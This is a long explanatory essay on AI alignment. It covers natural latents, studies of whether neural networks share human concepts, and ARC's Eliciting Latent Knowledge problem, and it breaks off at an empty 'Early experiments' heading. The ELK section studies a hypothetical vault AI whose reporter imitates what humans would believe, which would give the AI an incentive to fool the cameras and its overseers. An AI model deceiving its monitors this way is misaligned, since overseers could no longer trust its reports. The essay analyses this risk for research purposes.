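The paper works through an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. Before she starts, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so $\varepsilon_{med}$ is 0. The majority result of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch will usually have the same majority. Calculated over all possible pairs of totals, the uncertainty about the first batch's majority that remains after seeing the second batch is 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore implies that someone who knows the bias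 is uncertain about Carol's majority result by at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The true limit is 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly, which leaves only one of the two redundancy errors above zero.

Wentworth and Lorell check this figure with a rough estimate that also shows where the error comes from. After 1,000 flips, Carol knows the bias to within about 0.03. If the coin is further than that from fair, both batches will almost certainly have the same majority. If it is closer, the second batch is nearly useless for predicting the first, which leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty. The chance of such a coin is about 6%, so the average is about 0.06 bits. The average error can therefore be small when translation is nearly perfect in most cases but fails almost completely in a few. Those few cases could matter most for an AI that searches for unusual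 ways to satisfy a goal.

Temperature is the paper's standard physical example. The observables are small regions of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, each containing a huge number of molecules. Measuring any one region gives a very precise estimate of the whole gas's temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Temperature also mediates, because collisions scramble the details until, once the temperature is known, the exact motions of molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about those in a distant region. If two physicists agreed about what to expect from each region, and their latents explained why the regions matched, both of their models would contain something equivalent to temperature.

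The 2024 introduction shows how the natural latent changes with the set-up. If gas can flow in and out and a piston can compress it, an observer needs two of temperature, pressure and density, and can calculate the third from the gas law. If two pistons push against each other, the gases on either side may differ in temperature and density but will settle at the same pressure, so only pressure is a natural latent across both. If the gas freezes into a solid block, its position and orientation become natural latents, because an observer can work out from any piece of a rigid object where the rest is.

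How small the errors can get depends on the noise. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), a sequel to the post on classical information theory, uses a slightly different measure of redundancy error: what the second observable would still reveal about the latent to someone who had already seen the first. The post calls this the remainder. Each observable has one, and for any latent the two remainders add up to

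$$R_1 + R_2 = I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2) + \varepsilon_{med}$$

where *I* stands for mutual information. For the bits that agree 90% of the time, Wyner's simplest exact mediator is a hidden fair coin that each bit copies with an error rate of about 5.3%. It contains 0.873 bits of information about the pair, and the bits share only 0.531, so the remainders add up to 0.342. Since no exact mediator is simpler, none can have a smaller total.

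The sequel also solves the case of two measurements whose errors follow a bell curve. If the latent must mediate exactly, each remainder rises towards half a bit as the measurements become more alike, and drops to zero only if they are identical. Allowing some mediation error reduces the remainders, but for closely matched measurements the best compromise still leaves about a fifth of a bit of each kind of error.

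The bias of a coin follows a similar pattern. A second batch of flips doubles the data and adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are. An agent who sees only one batch misses that half bit, which is small compared with the roughly 4.4 bits that a batch of 1,000 flips provides. Agents with different data about the same thing can therefore share most of a concept, but they shouldn't expect to share all of it.

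Another difficulty is that the 2025 paper uses a strict definition, which requires each observable to determine the latent, at least approximately. An older, looser definition allows the latent to contain random noise of its own. Researchers can test for the looser kind more easily in a dataset, by looking for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 prize for settling whether a strict natural latent exists, with a comparable error, wherever a loose one does. In August 2025, they published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They later found an invalid step they could not repair, and published a new proof in August 2026.

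### When the agents see the world differently

The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly about the observables. Wentworth and Lorell had already found in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that this requirement is hard to relax. Their counterexample is a communication line that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the line copies its input perfectly, while Bob is almost sure that it is broken and its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about one in a quadrillion.

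Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used to compare models. That is small compared with the million bits of the input. Alice's natural latent contains all million bits, while Bob's is empty because he thinks there is no connection to explain. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. So two agents can be close by a standard measure and both have excellent natural latents, even though those latents contain very different amounts of information.

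Some readers doubted that this was a flaw. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how a neuroscientist thinks about the whole brain, so a small amount of evidence should be able to replace one set of concepts with another. The same reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep "the line works" and "the line is broken" as separate hypotheses, each with its own latents, instead of looking for one latent to cover both. These replies are persuasive about the example, since Alice and Bob would each bet a quadrillion to one against the other and so hardly agree. But they don't give a measure of agreement that would make the theorem work for agents whose predictions really are similar.

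Wentworth and Lorell considered several repairs, including a different measure of distance and a theory based on a single true distribution that both agents try to learn. They also proposed constructing a natural latent by randomly redrawing each observable given the others. Alice's and Bob's latents would still differ by about a million bits, but the two agents would agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implied about the line. A month after the post, they added a proof that this construction always gives some protection, though the guarantee weakens as the number of observables grows.

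Designers want an AI to predict better than they do, so requiring its predictions to match theirs exactly is demanding. But the predictions only have to match for the chosen observables. A physician in the 1600s and an AI with modern physiology would disagree about what bleeding does to a patient, but they might agree closely about how often a hot forehead goes with a hot chest. Concepts that rest on such everyday regularities are more likely to translate than concepts from a failed theory.

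Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same observables. Three flips of a biased coin have no natural latent if each flip counts as a separate observable. Each flip is a single bit, so a redundant latent would have to amount to the flip itself, and one flip doesn't determine the others. If they flip the coin 1,000 times and treat the first 500 flips as one observable and the rest as another, the coin's bias is approximately a natural latent.

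Dogs need similar treatment, because a single dog may have three legs and so isn't enough to establish what dogs are generally like. Wentworth and Lorell therefore take large random groups of dogs as the observables, and the general properties of dogs are the natural latent. A commenter on the 2024 introduction objected that this is circular, because nobody can assemble a group of dogs without already having the concept. Wentworth compared it to a pair of equations that define *x* in terms of *y* and *y* in terms of *x*. Such equations usually have only a few solutions. Standard clustering methods find them by starting from a guess about which animals belong together, then repeatedly calculating what each group has in common and revising the groups.

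The commenter had also objected that someone must first decide which features to compare, such as fur or barking, and that people choose those because they know what dogs are like. Wentworth agreed that this was a separate question. He expects the choice to matter little, because dogs stand out as a group whether the features come from their faces, their coats or their genes. This is plausible for animals, whose features have a common cause in their genes and ancestry, but less obvious for kindness or fairness.

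*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026) adds that natural latents belong to a particular environment. Aliens who had never visited Earth might have none of our concepts, even the natural ones, and would acquire some of them only by observing Earth. Today's language models have mostly observed human-written text and human feedback, and very little of the physical world. A language model and a child who has played with dogs have learned from different observables, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to them.

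The theory treats minds as ideal Bayesian reasoners, although neither brains nor neural networks contain a labelled causal graph. The same post defends this by claiming that an effective agent behaves approximately as though it had such a graph, and that researchers could in principle recover it from the agent's workings. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. It gives no method for finding a particular concept inside a neural network, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world.

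### Which human values qualify

The observables only have to be parts of the world that both agents make predictions about, and nobody has to look at them. In the spacecraft example, either half of the plaque would be enough to show whether the plaque was on board, so an AI with a good model of the spacecraft could easily represent what the customer cares about.

Fever should also fit the conditions well, since a patient's temperature affects readings from the mouth, the ear and the blood. Black bile should fit them poorly, because physicians inferred it from many signs, none of them conclusive, and a modern model would explain those signs by unrelated causes. A concept that fails the conditions may still have a translation, but there is no guarantee of one. A translation method could use the conditions to decide when to report an error instead of a match, which Wentworth's side of the argument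 with Demski requires.

Depression, as Demski describes it, fails both conditions. If poor sleep causes tiredness and tiredness causes low mood, these symptoms remain correlated even once we know the patient is depressed, so depression doesn't mediate between them. No single symptom is enough to establish depression, so it isn't redundant.

Redundancy is a particularly strong condition to impose on values. Someone who wants the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy may take a good harvest as a sign that they are, but not as proof. Similarly, many people want their friends to really have feelings, and would not accept any amount of behaviour as a substitute. If a value depends on something that the evidence doesn't determine, no natural latent over that evidence can capture it completely.

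*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by the same author as *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and coins as examples. They seldom discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, though these are closer to what alignment is supposed to protect. The post proposes a standard list of examples for testing the mathematics, starting with balls, oranges and a particular dog called Fido, and ending with monogamy and consciousness.

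The conditions are difficult to meet even for a familiar concept like monogamy. No single part of a couple's lives can establish that they are monogamous, because an affair might be hidden in another part, although one discovery can disprove it. A commenter on the 2024 introduction, *Natural Latents*, raised the general problem by asking how the theory handles synergistic information, which is only available when several parts are considered together. The simplest example is whether two coins match, since either coin alone gives no information about that. Many things people care about in a relationship, such as whether two people's feelings for each other are mutual, seem to depend on this kind of information.

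Even ordinary objects can be hard cases. The 2024 introduction treats a particular wooden chair as a clear success, because each of its parts shows where the chair is and which way it faces. But one reader of the 2026 list doubted that chairs in general form a natural category. Rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, so the category seems to depend on what people want to do. An AI with no use for seats might have no reason to group them.

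Another reader suggested adding honesty to the list, and questioned whether the concept would mean anything to a superintelligence. People who put out poisoned bait deceive ants, but nobody calls this dishonest, because people don't regard ants as parties to a conversation. If honesty applies only between agents who communicate on roughly equal terms, an AI far more capable than people might understand the concept perfectly but not apply it to people. Others replied with examples from war, where an ambush seems acceptable but a false surrender does not. One suggested that the word contains a judgement about whether the behaviour is bad. If so, two agents who agreed about every fact could still disagree about what was honest.

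Wentworth and Lorell have an answer for things that people make up, such as laws. People can change their laws, but only by changing how police, courts and citizens behave. As long as these groups mostly agree on what the law is, the law is redundant across them, and an alien who wanted to predict them would need to represent it. The same argument could apply to "honesty" if people use the word in similar ways. But the concept that translates would then be "what people call honest", which includes cases where somebody has fooled them.

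A commenter on the 2024 introduction made a similar point about goodness. Even if "good" is a natural concept, "seems good but is actually bad" is probably natural too, and a capable AI will have both. Anyone who looks for "good" inside the AI's model will need a way to avoid picking up a mixture of the two. The commenter expected this to be easy for "diamond" and much harder for human values.

The theory is still changing, which has made it harder to critique. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critical review of research on natural abstractions in March 2023, nine months before Wentworth and Lorell set out the mathematics of natural latents. Sam Eisenstat's "Condensation" is a rival mathematical theory of concepts, and a post from March 2026 compares the two. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* raises the question of how a mind stores overlapping concepts, which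 any such theory will have to answer. An orange is a fruit, but it also rolls and bounces like a ball, and it isn't clear whether one way of dividing up those properties fits the world better than others or whether each mind can choose its own.

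## Evidence on whether neural networks and people use the same concepts

The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which a concept must translate between ideal reasoners, but only measurements can establish whether trained networks contain human concepts. A neural network turns each sentence or picture into a long list of numbers, called a representation or an embedding. Researchers have compared these lists between networks, compared networks with people, and tried to find and change individual concepts inside a network.

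### Agreement between networks

Much of the recent work responds to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learned from text, images or sound. If so, every capable network would represent a concept like "diamond" in much the same way.

Two networks represent the same input as lists of numbers that differ in length and order, so the numbers can't be compared one by one. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network represents similarly. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours, the pictures that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for each caption with the language model, then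 counted how many of the picture's neighbours matched the caption's. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical pair, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, shares 13.5%. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with vision models, which Huh and colleagues took as a sign of convergence.

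Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among the items, and these also seemed to show more agreement in larger models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust these measures. First, with only 1,024 items, representations that contain thousands of numbers look somewhat alike by chance, and the effect grows as the representations get longer. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. Larger networks tend to have both longer representations and more layers, so their scores can rise even if they have nothing more in common.

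To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and then repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times to find the score that chance alone would rarely exceed, $c$. They then rescaled the real score, $s$, so that $c$ became 0 and perfect agreement stayed at 1:

$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\ 0\right)$$

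Gröger and colleagues corrected similarity scores for the agreement that chance alone can produce. If chance can produce a score of 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.17. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly the scores correlated with the language model's ability. For linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure, the correction lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. For the neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which items are close to each other, but not about how close they are.

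*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that this comparison changed two things at once. The global measures covered the whole collection, but they also depended on distances, which the neighbour lists ignore. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that did not compare distances. For each network, it joined all 1,024 items into a single tree with the shortest total length of links, then counted the links that two networks' trees shared. After the same correction, this score also rose with model size, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score.

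They then gave a shared link less weight if its length differed between the two networks. When a 10% difference cut a link's weight to about 0.39, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. A stricter rule is bound to lower the scores, so the drop alone proves little, but the advantage of larger models also shrank, which is more informative. The networks seem to share a pattern of what is related to what, even beyond immediate neighbours, but differ in the distances.

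All these results come from the same collection of 1,024 captioned pictures, and Koepke and colleagues show that they depend heavily on its small size. The nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may simply be the only other car. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that mentions the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLlama on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Agreement between pairs of vision models, and between pairs of language models, fell far less. Agreement between vision and language models remained stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. The two kinds of model therefore agree about broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently.

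Short captions leave out most of what a picture shows, which might explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues tested this with machine-written captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved agreement at first, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that ranks every pair of items by similarity, a vision model and a language model then reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. On CKA, which mostly reflects the coarsest differences, they reached 83–92%.

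More capable models may not close the gap either. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, some of them recent. The trend Huh found partly continued when they measured ability by how well a model predicts text, but levelled off when they measured it by tests of reasoning and knowledge. They compared the language models only with existing versions of the vision model DINOv2, so agreement might still rise if both kinds of model improved together.

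Networks that learned from different kinds of data still group cars together, which somewhat eases the worry that an AI's concepts will be wholly alien. But a diamond maximizer has to distinguish diamond from cut glass, and shared coarse categories could group both as "gemstones".

### Translation without a dictionary

Networks that learn from the same kind of data represent it similarly enough to pass a stricter test. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one text model's embeddings into another's without ever seeing the same text in both. This resembles learning to translate between two languages from two libraries with no books in common and no dictionary.

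The program vec2vec converts embeddings from either of two models into a shared intermediate form and then into the other model's format. It has no correct translations to learn from, so it is trained to meet indirect requirements. It must produce translations that a second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, classifies as genuine. Translating an embedding into the other format and back must return roughly the original, and texts with similar embeddings before translation must still have similar ones afterwards. De Blanc's method for moving a goal between two models also matched them by structure alone, but his models had only a handful of states, while these embeddings contain hundreds of numbers.

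For each pair of models, Jha and colleagues used two separate sets of a million short passages from questions and Wikipedia answers. They translated the embedding of a new text and checked whether the result was closer to the correct embedding than to any other text's embedding. The table gives the median and range across pairs of models, counting each direction of translation separately.

| Texts tested | Number of candidates | Median exact matches | Range |
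|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 8,192 | 99% | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 97% | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 24% | 1–100% |
| Wikipedia passages, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 20% | 0–72% |

Six of the twenty translation directions in the first row were easy because the models shared an underlying design and their embeddings nearly matched without translation. Between models of different designs, using the embeddings unchanged worked no better than guessing, so the high scores there are due to the translation. CLIP, which learned partly from images, was much harder to translate, which is consistent with the gap between vision and language.

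Jha and colleagues argue that text models share a universal structure that a program can learn and use. Their results on Wikipedia passages and tweets support this, but the poor results on many medical records show that a translation learned on one kind of text may not work on another. Training was also unstable, so they had to start it several times and keep the best attempt. For one pair of models, leaving out any of the main components of their method reduced exact matches from 91% to zero.

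A hospital would want to translate between a family's concept of strength and an AI's model. The family cannot supply a million embeddings, and people's concepts may differ more from a text model's than two text models' concepts differ from each other.

### Comparing networks with people

Researchers can compare a network with people by asking both to make the same judgements. In *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Du and colleagues (2025) showed models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Given a hammer, a saw and a banana, a person will probably pick the banana, but people might disagree more about a hammer, a saw and a nail. The researchers collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from a language model and from a model that also handles images. They then looked for a short list of numbers for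 each object that would predict the choices.

Each resulting list had 66 numbers, many with an obvious meaning. Grouping the objects by their lists gave groups much like those people make. The lists also corresponded to activity in human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues describe the models' concepts as similar but not identical to human ones.

Demski's warning about judging an AI only by its outputs applies to these choices, since a model may have learned only what people tend to say about hammers and bananas. The brain comparison doesn't rule this out, because the researchers derived the 66 numbers from the same choices.

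In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of a range of language models with results from 1970s psychology experiments, in which people sorted everyday items into categories and rated how typical each item was. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. When the researchers grouped words by their embeddings, the groups matched the human categories well above chance, but the embeddings reflected typicality only weakly. The researchers suggest that language models compress information more aggressively than people do, while people keep distinctions that are useful in context.

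Shani's models and people therefore share broad categories but disagree more within them, as Koepke's vision and language models do with each other. Typicality can matter to a goal. For example, an AI that knows which animals are birds, but not which ones people usually have in mind when they say "bird", might choose penguins for someone who asked to see more birds in their garden.

Both studies concern ordinary objects, for which agreement should be easiest. Neither tests concepts such as honesty or a patient's wellbeing.

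### Changing one concept at a time

Designers also need to find a concept inside a network and act on it without disturbing other concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether current methods allow this. They ran about 382,000 generated sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The sentences varied in four known ways: tense, active or passive voice, sentiment, and subject area.

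Researchers have looked for these concepts with two common tools. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property from a network's internal numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites those numbers as a longer list in which most entries are zero. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will represent one thing.

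Probes identified the concepts best unless the training sentences almost always paired one concept with another, such as science with positive sentiment. Most of the autoencoders' features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe's accuracy generally kept improving until it used about ten of them.

Mueller and colleagues then tried steering, which means changing a feature directly to alter what the network does. They set the feature that best tracked a concept to five times its highest value in training, then used probes on the last layer to see which concepts changed. The intended concept usually became stronger, but several unrelated concepts changed too.

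They measured selectivity by dividing the intended effect by the sum of the side effects. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder, so the side effects together were typically larger than the intended effect. Each side effect could still be fairly small, since the sum covers every value of the other three concepts. A few features scored much higher, up to 1.29.

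Each feature that Mueller and colleagues steered influenced several concepts by itself, even though it had appeared to represent only one. Interference between features wasn't the cause, because steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Engineers who check only what a feature responds to could therefore be badly wrong about what changing it will do.

Better steering may be possible, because Mueller and colleagues made large changes to one feature at a time, although each concept was spread over about ten. They also cite earlier work which found that most features that detect a concept in the input don't control it in the output. But their sentences came from an artificial grammar with only four concepts. This makes the side effects more worrying, because real text contains far more concepts that changing a feature could disturb.

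### Finding any algorithm in any network

A search for a concept can also succeed too easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a method for showing that a network carries out a particular algorithm. In one example, the network should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task records in one internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

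To look for this variable in a network, researchers learn a reversible map from the network's internal numbers to a new list of numbers, part of which is supposed to hold the variable. They run the network on two sentences, copy that part of the list from one run into the other, convert the list back and let the network finish. If its answer changes as the algorithm predicts, the change counts as evidence that the network uses the variable.

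Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, this test can always succeed. Under five assumptions, *any* algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto *any* network that performs it. The assumptions are fairly mild:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Every layer of the network keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the internal numbers leads to each possible answer.
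- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers.

The result arises because, if the whole input can still be identified from a layer, a sufficiently complicated map can calculate the variable from scratch and then choose internal numbers that lead to the required answer. Researchers then mistakenly credit the network with the map's calculation.

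In the experiments, such maps worked even without the last assumption. Sutter and colleagues used versions of the language model Pythia with between 31 and 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The two smallest never learn the task with the names. Complicated maps matched the algorithm perfectly to every version before any training, when the parameters were still random. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the space of internal numbers, came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained network.

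This matters for ontology identification because engineers who want to tie a goal to "infection" need a function from the machine's internal numbers to infections. If they accept any function that fits their examples, they may well find one in a network that doesn't represent infections. With AIXI, nobody knew a rule for finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program. By Sutter's theorem, even finding a rule that works is no evidence that the program represents diamonds if the rule can be arbitrarily complicated. A goal attached through such a rule would depend on a calculation the engineers had unknowingly supplied, and there would be no reason for it to keep tracking infections as the machine learned more medicine.

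Engineers could accept only simple maps, such as linear ones, but might then miss concepts that the network stores in some other way. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although some concepts need several dimensions. Linear maps therefore seem a sensible place to start, but the lack of known exceptions may partly reflect where researchers have looked.

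Testing a map on new cases offers more protection, because the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that the learned version will work elsewhere. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, the maps failed. Engineers could use such failures to reject a map that had only memorized its examples. But they can do this only where they know the right answer, and the most important cases may be those that people cannot check. Research on eliciting latent knowledge addresses such cases.

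### Present, located and stable under optimization

Three claims about a concept such as "diamond" are easy to confuse: that the network has it, that engineers can locate it, and that it still identifies diamonds when a system optimizes for it.

The first claim has good evidence for broad categories of everyday objects and weaker evidence for distinctions within those categories. These studies barely cover the moral and personal concepts that matter most for alignment.

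The second claim has partial support. A simple probe trained on labelled examples can find tense or sentiment in a small language model. Sutter's theorem shows why the probe has to be simple and why engineers should test it on new cases. Mueller's experiments show that engineers who find a concept may still be unable to change it without changing others.

None of these studies tests the third claim. Mueller and colleagues set their features by hand, and the other studies measured agreement on ordinary text, pictures and video. As with Turner's robot, a feature that tracks diamond in every test might also respond to a fake the engineers never thought of, and a machine searching for ways to raise the feature could settle on that fake. To test the claim, researchers would have to let a system search for ways to raise the feature, then check whether it had found real diamond.

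## Eliciting latent knowledge: getting a model to report what it represents

Engineers could ask a network whether a diamond is real instead of searching the network for its concept of diamond. A system that can predict how a fake diamond will look to every camera must in some way represent that the diamond is fake. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the system to report this, including when people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, posed the problem in December 2021. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's, and noted that this is close to ontology identification.

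### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond from thieves. Its sensors and moving parts are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI runs them. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

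This search rates a plan that makes the camera show a safe diamond as highly as one that keeps the diamond safe. The owner could install more cameras to watch the first one, but the AI would then search for plans that look good on all of them. Christiano and colleagues would rather use what the predictor already computes. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief swaps in a replica, its calculations must have taken the swap into account.

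They therefore add a second output, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The designers can't train it on the cases that matter most, because people would often label those wrongly. But they can train it on easy cases, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any viewer can tell what happened. They hope it will then also answer correctly in hard cases. This hope is reasonable because the predictor already represents what is going on, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

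### Two reporters with the same score

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with networks of variables, like the carer's causal graph. The person's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's network might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space.

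A *direct translator* calculates the person's variable from the predictor's. It finds the points that contain the diamond and reports which of the person's options they fall under. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and reports what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Label from a person | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
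|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| The thief takes it, and the person labelling the footage misses a visible clue | Yes | No | Yes |
| The thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | Yes, if anyone labels it | No | Yes |

Well-chosen training data would contain only cases like the top two, where both reporters match every label. Training reduces the error on the labels, so it favors neither reporter. If the data includes a few cases like the third, the simulator scores better because it copies people's mistakes. After training, the vault's AI may search for plans that the reporter approves of. If the reporter is a human simulator, the AI will again have an incentive to fool the camera.

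Better labels would help up to a point. Someone could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the other viewers, and then label the footage themselves. If they exploit a software flaw that no viewer thought of, a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer will get the case wrong, but one that draws every conclusion a person could have drawn will get it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack that relies on an undiscovered fact about transistors.

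AI assistants could help people discover such facts, but training a network may find them far more efficiently than science does. People could also try adopting whatever model predicts the footage best. In the worst case, that model has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and they could no longer label anything except the footage.

### Penalizing complicated and slow reporters

When both reporters fit the labels, the designers can add a penalty to favour one of them. An obvious choice is to penalize complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms.

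The counterexample is a very large predictor. The translator grows as the predictor's model becomes less like the person's, while the simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the person's model. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator needs 50 million parameters. If the predictor represents solid objects, a translator might need only 1 million. If it represents molecules, atoms or quantum fields instead, the translator gets larger with each step away from everyday objects and may eventually need more than 50 million. The penalty would then select the simulator. Restricting the reporter to a single question doesn't prevent this, because the translator for that one question could still be larger than the simulator.

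Christiano and colleagues don't think a predictor based on fundamental physics is likely. They worry more about networks whose workings are messy and match no human abstraction, which could also make the translation long. Their example complicates the advice, drawn from Sutter and colleagues' theorem, to accept only simple maps, because a simple map that fits all the labels may capture what people believe instead of what is true.

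A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to reason through a person's model to answer even one question, while the translator can look up conclusions that the predictor has already reached. But a predictor might have 10¹³ variables, and a lookup that involves many of them could take longer than imitating a person. For the penalty to work, the training cases must require reasoning that is hard for the simulator and that the predictor has already done. A hard case such as an encrypted message may not qualify, because it could be equally too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the one for complexity, and they leave open whether a clever choice of cases could make the penalty work.

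A variant penalizes a reporter for waiting until late in the calculation of the predictor, which computes the predicted footage last. Suppose a thief puts up a screen that hides the theft, and the screen later tears. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, while the simulator can answer only after the predictor has worked out whether anyone will see the tear. The penalty favors the simulator, however, if a careful thief rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, so the fastest reporter answers "yes" then, before it is settled whether the diamond is safe.

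These examples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however training shapes a network, so they reject any proposal for which they can describe one plausible failure. They fear that a method that only tends to work could stop working soon after AI systems become able to outsmart people. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a guaranteed method is possible. The hypothetical thief gives people who expect easy cases to generalize to hard ones no reason to change their minds, but they have no proof that they are right.

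### What a reliable method would imply

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, written in response to ARC's report, asks what would follow if a reliable method existed. The method receives a predictor and a set of easy cases that people have labelled correctly, and must produce a reporter that meets two conditions. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes". It must also answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

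Designers could build on this modest-sounding result by using the method repeatedly. Every "yes" is correct, so they can add the new case to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor that computes something useful about the remaining cases, they can continue until the reporters together answer every case correctly. The essay does not prove that the process would get that far.

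Some of those cases will be very strange, and how people extend a concept to strange cases depends partly on what they want it for. In the comments, the argument's defender imagines surgery that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. Someone who asked only whether the dog would be healthy would not want the reporter to answer "yes". But a mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To treat the two cases differently, the reporter would seemingly need to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds, though its training data contained only answers to factual questions.

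One commenter suggested that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" in unclear cases, such as when a plan takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it. An AI could then choose plans whose results are clear. For example, if people want nobody to burn in a volcano, the AI can keep everyone well away from volcanoes without deciding which arrangements of molecules count as a person. But the essay argues that knowing where to stop extending a concept requires knowing people's values.

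Another commenter argued that the essay changes its subject halfway through, from cases in which the question has an objective answer to cases in which it no longer has a clear meaning. If the set includes both, there was little reason to expect that suitable predictors would always exist, so it is not surprising that assuming they do leads to a strange conclusion.

This objection succeeds as a defence of ARC's project, which is limited to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers. The dog example is still a useful warning, because "Is the dog healthy?" sounds straightforward, and someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't know there was anything to clarify.

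### Early experiments

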